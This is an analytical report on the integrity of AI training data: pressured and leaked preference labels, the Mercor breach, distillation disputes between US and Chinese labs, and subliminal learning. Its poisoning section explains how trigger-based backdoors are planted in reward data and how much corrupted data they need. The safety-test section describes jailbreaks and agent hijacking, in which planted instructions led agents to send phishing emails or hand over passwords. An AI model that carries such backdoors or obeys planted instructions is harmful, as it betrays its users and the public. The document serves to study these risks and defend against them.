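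Pay can also fall abruptly. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* describes Musen, a project that paid thousands of Mercor contractors $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project and offered them work on a new one at $16. Mercor said the change would give them steadier earnings.

Katya could refuse, and at first she did close the page, so none of this is coercion in the strict sense. But a person who needs rent money and can lose a project overnight has good reason to give reviewers whatever they seem to want. That insecurity may make the labels better if reviewers want careful judgments, but worse if they want speed or are mistaken about what a good answer looks like. Mercor's monitoring software could presumably record how long a task took, but not whether the worker believed the answer.

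*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that companies had removed multiple contractors from OpenAI projects for letting AI do their work. One contractor said supervisors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. An internal document instructed reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it was unreliable, and not to tell contractors what had raised their suspicion. One warning sign was finishing a task very quickly. Mercor said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

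AI-written labels probably do more harm than random ones. When many workers guess, their errors mostly cancel out, but when they all consult the same chatbot, their labels share its preferences, and the reward model learns those preferences as though they were human. This resembles the example in which 40% of labels follow the supervisor, with the chatbot in the supervisor's place. The removals do not show how common the practice is, because they count only the workers whom supervisors caught. In an earlier experiment, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked crowd workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. That figure may be too high for preference labels, because writing is easier to hand over to a model than a choice between two answers.

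Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Indeed, if 1% of workers always choose the answer they think is worse, the share recorded for A in the earlier example drops only from 80% to 79.4%. A resentful workforce could distort the results more, as could a saboteur with a more specific aim.

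### Whether working conditions change the labels

Experiments on paid online work provide some evidence about incentives, although most predate reward models for chatbots. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied the pay for simple tasks such as putting traffic images in order. People who earned more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate. Low pay alone therefore does not show that labels are bad, and a developer cannot assume that doubling the rate will improve them.

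What the payment rewards seems to matter more. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality on tasks where extra effort helps, such as proofreading, if the bonus was large enough. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested various social and financial incentives on people answering questions about a website. Workers were more accurate when the researchers both offered them money and asked them to think about how their peers would respond. Most other incentives had weak effects.

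Paying people to match their peers works when the peers are usually right. But a worker who is paid for agreement may judge two answers to a legal problem by which one would look better to a hurried layperson, and choose that one even if she has spotted an error in it. A bonus meant to improve quality can therefore bias the labels.

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed and interviewed image annotators at labeling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, and found direct pressure on how they labeled. Clients and managers decided what the categories meant, and annotators had little say even where the categories were arbitrary. Some of this is legitimate, because a client is entitled to define what it is paying for. It becomes a problem when the developer later presents the labels as what people in general prefer.

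There seems to be no published experiment that compares reward models trained on coerced and free workers' judgements of the same answers. Researchers could not ethically coerce workers to run one, but they could have free workers relabel some answers that an existing workforce had judged under quotas, or randomly vary quotas and job security within lawful limits. There is also little evidence on how distress affects labels. Someone who has read two hundred violent passages might begin to rate violence as milder than other people would, but the reporting on Sama did not test for this. Until someone does such studies, evidence that a company mistreated its workers is a good reason to check their labels but does not prove that the labels are wrong.

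### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from computers that installed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack, and that outside investigators were looking into the breach. Mercor did not answer specific questions about what the thieves had taken.

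Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the thieves also had customers' training datasets were unconfirmed when Nolan wrote. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' claims, lists the alleged contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

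Those three categories already add up to about 4.15 terabytes, so preference labels cannot have been a large part of the haul by size. They could still have been a large part of its value, because text takes up little space. A million labels at ten kilobytes each, enough for a prompt and two moderate-length answers, would take up ten gigabytes, less than 0.3% of the total.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. The Next Web explains that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers choose their data, instruct their labelers and plan their training. These methods may be more useful to a rival than the labels, since a company that knows how to write good instructions can commission its own labels. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. In July, 茄子 (2026), citing Wired, wrote in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* that Meta had still not resumed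 work. The same article reported that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation. Losing Meta evidently did not make other customers leave in large numbers.

The first class action over the Mercor breach, filed on April 1, alleged that it had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. By late April there were at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Hausfeld, a law firm representing workers, lists recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, banking details, and screenshots that monitoring software took on workers' own devices among the data involved in its *Mercor Data Breach*. Some of the claims PYMNTS reports go beyond poor security.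 Workers allege that Mercor gave clients data from monitoring workers' computers, used recorded job interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other people may own. If these allegations are true, Mercor had acquired some of its data improperly even before the breach.

No model is publicly known to have been trained on the stolen material. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter expects developers, especially Chinese ones, to try to get it, but identifies none that has. He also says it is unclear how much labeled data leaked. The alleged price was $1 million for a copy that the seller could also sell to others. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer could have received work that cost many times the price. This would give developers a reason to buy the material, but it does not show that any did.

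### Sales to Chinese developers

A separate dispute in late 2026 involved data that Mercor sold openly. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, citing a Forbes article, reports that the founders of the rival data companies Micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company had Chinese customers but said they provided less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

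EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarizes an investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives feedback. Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. The estimate is secondhand, from two entrepreneurs who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

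If Mercor owned the data it sold, the buyer obtained it properly, whatever one thinks of the buyer. The case would be different if Mercor had resold labels that an American developer had paid for and had exclusive rights to under a contract. Forbes described standardized datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, so Mercor may have had the right to sell the data, but the published reports do not establish who held the rights in each case.

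Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the United States should use existing law to stop American data companies from supplying Chinese labs. The argument is about who receives the data, so it would apply equally to labels that willing, well-paid workers had made for training.

### What a buyer of leaked labels cannot check

If a developer bought a file of preference labels from thieves, every judgment in it might be an expert's honest opinion. The developer would still have no dependable way to confirm that, because the people who could vouch for the file are the victims of the theft.

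Tampering is hard to find in data about opinions. Suppose someone has reversed 1% of the labels and the buyer hires its own experts to recheck 500. At the rate of agreement in the InstructGPT paper, the experts would disagree with about 135 labels even if none had been reversed. The reversed labels would add two or three disagreements, while chance alone would often move the total by ten in either direction. A lawful customer could compare its copy with the vendor's original, but a buyer of stolen data cannot ask Mercor for the original.

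Labels can be useless or even harmful without the instructions that workers followed. Suppose a safety team asks workers to mark the *more* dangerous of two answers, so that it can train a detector of dangerous text. A buyer who gets only the marks may take them for ordinary preferences and train a model to give dangerous answers. The buyer would probably notice this mistake by checking a sample, but would find it much harder to notice that the workers had instructions to ignore factual errors and judge only tone because another team was checking the facts. Katya's second project at Mercor covered both how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, and a single column of scores from such a project could easily mislead someone without the guide.

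A leaked archive may also contain test questions, because companies like Mercor help to evaluate models as well as train them. A Mercor guide cited by EconoTimes describes 1,928 tasks for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model and a separate benchmark of 480 tasks for measuring the improvement. Nothing suggests that these tasks leaked. But if a leaked archive held two such sets without labels, a buyer could train on both, and the benchmark score could then overstate how well the model handles new tasks.

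Lawful customers face a milder form of this problem. In Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), former employees described an embezzler who had been lead manager on the Anthropic account. Infiltration is more worrying than embezzlement, which does not by itself damage labels. A customer who believes that a physician judged its medical answers may be relying on someone with a false identity. Still, a lawful customer can demand an investigation, have the vendor redo the work, or sue.

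### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning* means putting examples into training data so that the model learns a behavior the attacker chose. The most worrying version is a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. The unhappy contractor who picked bad answers did a little damage across all of the model's behavior. An attacker who concentrates on one trigger can do more with fewer examples, because no labels from honest workers contradict those examples.

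Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who posed as a labeler. The attacker added a secret trigger to some prompts and marked the harmful answer as the better one. Corrupting about 0.5% of the labels made the reward model much worse at recognizing harmful answers when the trigger was present, but the attacker had to corrupt around 5% before the backdoor reliably reached the language model trained against those scores. The reward model gave some accidental protection, because 5% is a lot for a single worker among thousands to corrupt, but someone who stole the whole dataset could quickly alter that much.

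Other attackers might want to promote something rather than cause obvious harm. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs that favored answers mentioning a chosen subject in a positive or negative way. When these pairs made up 1% to 5% of the data, the finished model tended to mention the subject with the intended attitude. A buyer testing such a model for dangerous answers might find nothing wrong with it.

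In pretraining, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share, so a large dataset may not dilute the effect of a few bad files. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behavior was simple and harmless, and the models were small by current standards, so it is not certain that so few documents could plant more damaging behavior in a leading model.

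All three experiments show what an attacker with access to training data could do. None of them used labels stolen from Mercor, and there is no public evidence that anyone tampered with those labels. But a buyer deciding whether to trust them has to consider what the seller was able to do. Criminals trying to extort money from AI companies had the files, and the buyer would be relying on the criminals' good faith.

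### Fixing the labels and compensating the people

Collecting new judgments is the best test for both kinds of fault. A developer can give a sample of the doubtful comparisons to people who work without quotas or threats, then compare their labels with the originals. The new labels should differ in a consistent direction if the original workers were choosing whatever pleased a supervisor, and should match, apart from ordinary disagreement, if accurate labels were merely leaked. This check is much better at detecting a broad slant than a backdoor, because a sample is likely to miss a rare trigger.

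Passing this check would not make stolen labels acceptable to use. The argument from deterrence is strong here, because a developer who pays $1 million gives the next thief a reason to try. The labels may also contain other people's private information. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read users' conversations, and Cox reports that personal details sometimes got past the software meant to remove them. A leak of such labels would expose users who had no part in the dispute between the thief, the data company and its customers.

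When workers are pressured, the developer usually shares responsibility, because it sets the price, the deadline and the instructions even when another company does the hiring. But deleting the model would do little for the workers at Sama, who would still have read the same passages for the same wages. Back pay and proper counseling would help them directly, and the developer would owe them the back pay even if every label they produced was correct. If a developer finds that pressure also distorted the labels, it should collect new ones under better conditions and retrain, for the sake of the people who will rely on the model.

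## Copying restricted models: the distillation dispute

A developer that wants expert judgments without hiring experts can get them from a rival's model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek did this by using Claude as a reward model that graded answers against written criteria. Most of the disputed copying is ordinary distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. American companies and officials object to how their Chinese rivals got access. They also claim that models copied without permission are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards.

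### The accusations

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other leading labs, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic published a more detailed account on February 23, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

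Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. It noticed MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

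In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a memo that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports. The broadest accusation came on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI released *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

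Some details are puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 might explain this. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI gives away that model's weights under a license that lets people build on them, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it.

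On September 30 OpenAI described a campaign it had stopped in July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the campaign aimed to extract *protected reasoning*, the model's internal record of working through a task, which can contain information missing from the final answer. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and by July 28 the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution.

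None of the accusers objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The alleged wrongs are opening accounts under false pretenses, evading limits on where a company sells its service, and breaking terms that forbid using a model's answers to train a competitor. OpenAI stresses that nobody broke into a database or read stored conversations. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, companies paid for some of the access they used, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The alleged conduct is more like buying goods under a false name, for a use the seller has forbidden, than downloading a pirate library.

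### The replies

When US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on September 9 China's Ministry of Commerce called the technique neutral and said the agencies' accusations lacked factual and legal grounds.

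The complaint is about false accounts and broken terms, so defending the technique itself mostly fails to address it. The defense is stronger on legal grounds. Distillation is not illegal, and a company's terms of service are a contract with its customers. American copyright law generally requires a human author, so the companies can hardly claim copyright in most of what their models write. It is also debatable whether a seller should be able to forbid its customers to compete with it, but that does not excuse customers who lie about who they are.

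Another reply is that distillation explains less of China's progress than the US government thinks. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation's contribution can't be judged from the amount of copied text alone. If a company copied 10 billion tokens and pretrained on 10 trillion, the copied text would be only 0.1% of the total, but a small set of well-chosen examples can have a large effect in fine-tuning. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model.

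Anthropic has an interest in this argument. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that people who don't know how much of China's rapid progress came from American models would see that progress as evidence against the limits. That may be true, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to want independent evidence. The dispute over what caused the progress matters more for judging the companies than for judging their models. A student model that can write good code can do so whether its developer was inventive or copied well.

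The reply that appeals most to the public is that American labs did the same thing first. When Google and OpenAI complained of data theft in February, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* commented, "yes, you read that right". Anthropic is open to the same charge because it downloaded millions of pirated books, over which it agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

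This is a fair point about who may complain. Courts sometimes refuse to help claimants who have behaved badly in the matter at issue, under a doctrine called *unclean hands*, and a company that took books without permission is poorly placed to demand sympathy when somebody takes its model's answers. But its misconduct does not entitle Moonshot to open false accounts, and other people may object even if Anthropic may not. The charge also has no bearing on safety, because a Chinese model that helps with cyberattacks will do so even if everything the critics say about American labs is true.

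### The teacher's own training data

Writers and data workers whose material American labs took can complain of unauthorized copying without hypocrisy. Their material may also have reached the student models. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can reproduce much of the data its developer used to fine-tune it. They studied OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, including 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, let it continue from there, and compared its output with the published examples.

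In one case the model reproduced a math question with the same working and the same correct answer, but different wrong options. A standard text comparison scored the two versions' similarity at about 0.70, well below the 0.9 that usually counts as memorized, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99. The researchers conservatively estimated that text matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the copying. They also trained a base model on such recited text, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

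Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation partly amounts to training on the teacher's dataset. They tested only open models, and their method does not directly work on closed ones such as Claude, so the experiment does not establish that MiniMax or Moonshot received any of Anthropic's data. But if closed models also reproduce their training data, a student could contain material from an author or labeler who has never heard of the student's developer. A license from the teacher's owner would not necessarily cover that material. The student's developer would also have trouble removing it on request, because it would have no list of the teacher's training data.

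### Why a student might lack its teacher's safeguards

Anthropic said in its February report that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. OpenAI made a similar argument on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the copier gets the model's abilities but not the expensive guardrails.

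In the simplest form of distillation, the developer adjusts the student to lower this quantity:

loss = −average of log P(teacher's answer | prompt)

P is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer, and the average covers only the prompts in the copied data. If those prompts are all about programming, the student's response to a request for nerve gas has no effect on the loss. Whether it refuses depends on what it learned elsewhere and how much the programming training changes that.

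Refusals are especially likely to be missing from copied data. A team collecting solutions to coding problems has no reason to ask about nerve gas, and if the teacher model refuses a request, the team will probably discard the refusal as a failed answer. Developers can also teach refusals of their own. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek's models would learn to steer away from censored topics.

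Some safeguards are filters that companies run separately from the teacher model to block dangerous requests, and a student cannot learn a filter from the answers that got through it. But filters also keep dangerous answers out of the copied data, which may leave the student less capable of harm. The Decoder suggests this as one reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws, despite scoring well on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a dataset copied from Claude would contain few good answers to them.

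This protection may not last. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Anthropic's Claude Mythos at hacking. If both accounts are right, a company accused of the same kind of copying has built a model that is highly capable in the field Anthropic tries to block.

The student's developer may also have done less safety work. A developer that copies good answers can still add examples of refusals, hire people to attack the model, or delay release until it resists their attacks. These steps take time and money, and a company that copies to catch up quickly may skip them, though developers that copy nothing can skip them too.

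Lack of permission cannot by itself change how a student model behaves, just as a model trained on stolen files behaves no differently from one trained on identical purchased files. If Anthropic had licensed the same 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, the same training would have produced the same kind of student, with any hidden traits it picked up from Claude's answers.

Permission could affect the training data itself when a developer defends against copying. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to reduce what the copier gains. Anthropic is developing countermeasures with a similar purpose. A copier might then receive worse answers than a licensed customer would, and train its model on them. The agencies say Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such defenses. If the checks fail,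 the faults could end up in an open model that American businesses download, which is a good reason to avoid alterations that do more than make the copied answers less useful.

### Students made with permission

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that even models distilled with permission often lose their safeguards, which suggests that missing permission does not cause the loss. The researchers compared open models trained to reason step by step with matched versions that had only learned to follow instructions. Their safety score, the share of adversarial prompts that failed to produce a harmful response, fell from 80% to 20% in the distilled models.

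DeepSeek's R1-Distill models are a well-known example of open distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, and published the student models itself. The US agencies' allegation that R1 had learned from American models complicates the question of permission, but nobody needed a false account to use R1.

The comparison is cleaner for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's solutions and no teacher writes them. Kini and colleagues found that toxicity under neutral instructions averaged 17.7% in ordinary models and 31.4% in those trained this way. Fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning raised it to 41.9%. Training a model to solve harder problems can evidently damage its other behavior even when the model copies nothing from another.

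The damage sometimes made models refuse more, not less. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples, models refused about 83% of short, harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5% before. These were open models trained mainly for reasoning, and a developer with more resources could repair much of the damage before release. A large lab that distills its own model for customers has a strong reason to do so, because its name is on the product.

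OpenAI's experiment in its November post is also a case of distillation with permission, since OpenAI owned the teacher model. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI trained student models built on the same base model, some on the teacher's full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The students trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, so they became more capable of harm even though the distillation was permitted.

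Anthropic is probably right that a student model tends to lose safeguards unless its developer works to keep them, but the same is true of students made with permission. Knowing that the copying was illicit can still help in guessing how much safety work the developer did, because a licensing agreement might have required safety tests, and a company that opens thousands of false accounts may be careless about other obligations. Direct evidence of the company's safety work would be better than either inference.

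### Safety tests of the accused companies' models

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1 with 50 common *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked on R1, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published a larger comparison. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow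 the planted instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, so the results do not reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has weights that anyone can download, so open weights alone do not seem to explain the gap.

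CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more favorable results for a different company's model, released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 offensive cybersecurity requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. No public hijacking attack succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models tested, though not as long as the closed American ones.

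Even so, the safeguards had large gaps. GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, each of which could run for up to 300 turns. It apparently recognized malicious wording much better than dangerous work described in neutral terms. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

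The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from American models. If some of that data went into GLM-5.2, the model's refusals are hard to reconcile with the claim that unauthorized copying removes safeguards. Z.ai may have done its own safety work, concentrating on openly malicious requests, or GLM-5.2 may have learned some refusals from the American models' answers. CAISI's tests cannot distinguish these explanations.

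The comparison also favors the American models, because CAISI ran them in the safety tests with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 from its bare weights. This is a sensible way to compare what users of each would face, but it does not show whether the American models' weights are safer than Z.ai's. CAISI also did not test what happens when someone deliberately removes GLM-5.2's refusals, which anyone with the weights can do.

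Kimi K3 did worse in a preliminary joint assessment that the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI released in July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* Together with its weak scores for exploiting software flaws, this suggests that the model would carry out attacks but was less able to do so than its American rivals.

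In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and on another host without a filter, to see how much the set-up matters. But the model could reason before answering only on Moonshot's service, so either the filter or the reasoning could explain any difference in the results. A better comparison would change only the filter.

### Using an accused company's open model

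Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models too. A company's reasons for caution depend on what it wants the model to do. Suppose a hotel chain uses GLM-5.2 to summarize guest reviews. Whether the model answers biology questions hardly matters, because the chain's staff won't ask any. If the chain lets the model read email and issue refunds, resistance to hijacking becomes very important, because a guest could hide an instruction in a message. On this point, CAISI's results are fairly reassuring for GLM-5.2 and alarming for the older DeepSeek models. Both models' developers are accused of distillation, so the chain could not have used that accusation to determine which model was safer.

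Refusals of dangerous requests mainly protect other people from the model's user. Since anyone can download the weights and remove the refusals, the hotel chain would not make the public much safer by choosing another model. Public safety depended instead on the developer's decision to release the weights.

The chain should also include tests of the model's own work. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On a private CAISI test that required models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was smaller on a well-known public test of software repairs, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

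Some reasons for caution have nothing to do with the distillation allegations. A power company might reasonably refuse a model from a developer under a rival government's influence, even if the developer had copied nothing, because a backdoor in the model could be disastrous. A ban covering every business would be harder to defend, because the hotel chain could switch models if its review summaries were bad.

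Whether it is acceptable to use the model at all is a separate question. The hotel chain never agreed to Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms and opened no false accounts. Even Mukherjee and Chang's proposed presumption of taint would not apply, because it requires a court to have already found copyright infringement. The best argument for refusing to use the model is that a boycott would deter unauthorized distillation by reducing the developer's reward. Downloading free weights pays Z.ai nothing directly, but wide use makes a developer more valuable, and CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

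It would also punish companies on the word of their competitors and of a government engaged in a trade dispute with China. A buyer who takes the allegations seriously could ask developers which models' answers they trained on and what safety work they did afterward, and give more business to those that can document both.

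## Experiments on whether the source of data changes behavior

A developer that trains on another model's answers can read them first and remove anything harmful. If this filtering made the data safe, the developer would not need to know which model wrote it. Researchers have tested this by changing which model wrote the training data while keeping its visible content nearly the same. In related experiments, they kept the answers the same and changed the reason stated for them in the text.

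### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal learning* occurs when a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, mainly using OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work on small open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

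The researchers made a teacher by giving an ordinary model an added instruction, for example that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, filtered out every reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a student, which began as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those lists. They trained a control student on lists from a model without the instruction, then asked both students to name their favorite animal.

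Preferences for politicians carried over more strongly than preferences for animals. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, although the filtered data never mentioned him. The control student named him in about 0.06%.

When the researchers replaced the numbers with chess moves, the traits still carried over, but less strongly. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

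The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not run this check on the politician data, but the panda result suggests that a person reading the lists would have noticed nothing.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain the effect with a quantity they call the preference gap. In simplified form, for any list of numbers,

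gap = log P(list | owl instruction) − log P(list | neutral instruction)

A positive gap means the instruction made the list more probable. The average gap in the owl-loving teacher's own lists is provably never negative, and is positive whenever the instruction changes what the teacher writes at all.

An invented example shows how such a small bias adds up. Let each number be a choice between odd and even, and let the owl instruction raise the chance of an odd number from 50% to 52%. The average gap per number is then

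0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008

Given one ten-number list from each teacher, even the best possible guesser would identify the owl-loving teacher's list only about 54% of the time. But 10,000 lists contain 100,000 numbers, with a total gap of about 80, so a statistician who knew what to look for would almost certainly be able to tell the two full datasets apart. A classifier can therefore do little better than chance on single lists even when the whole dataset is strongly biased.

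Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. A single example's gap barely predicted how far that example moved the student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they trained students on groups of examples with different average gaps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's total movement after 200 steps was between 0.77 and 0.85.

The lists from the owl-loving model differ from the control lists, even if no reader can see the difference. Subliminal learning is therefore consistent with the argument that identical files produce identical models, regardless of who owns the files.

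Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank limits how complex the add-on can be. As the researchers raised the rank, the effect grew and then shrank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights instead.

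The effect also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen student trained from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training examples. With no instruction, it named wolves in 13% of its answers, not far above the 9% baseline reported by Nief and colleagues.

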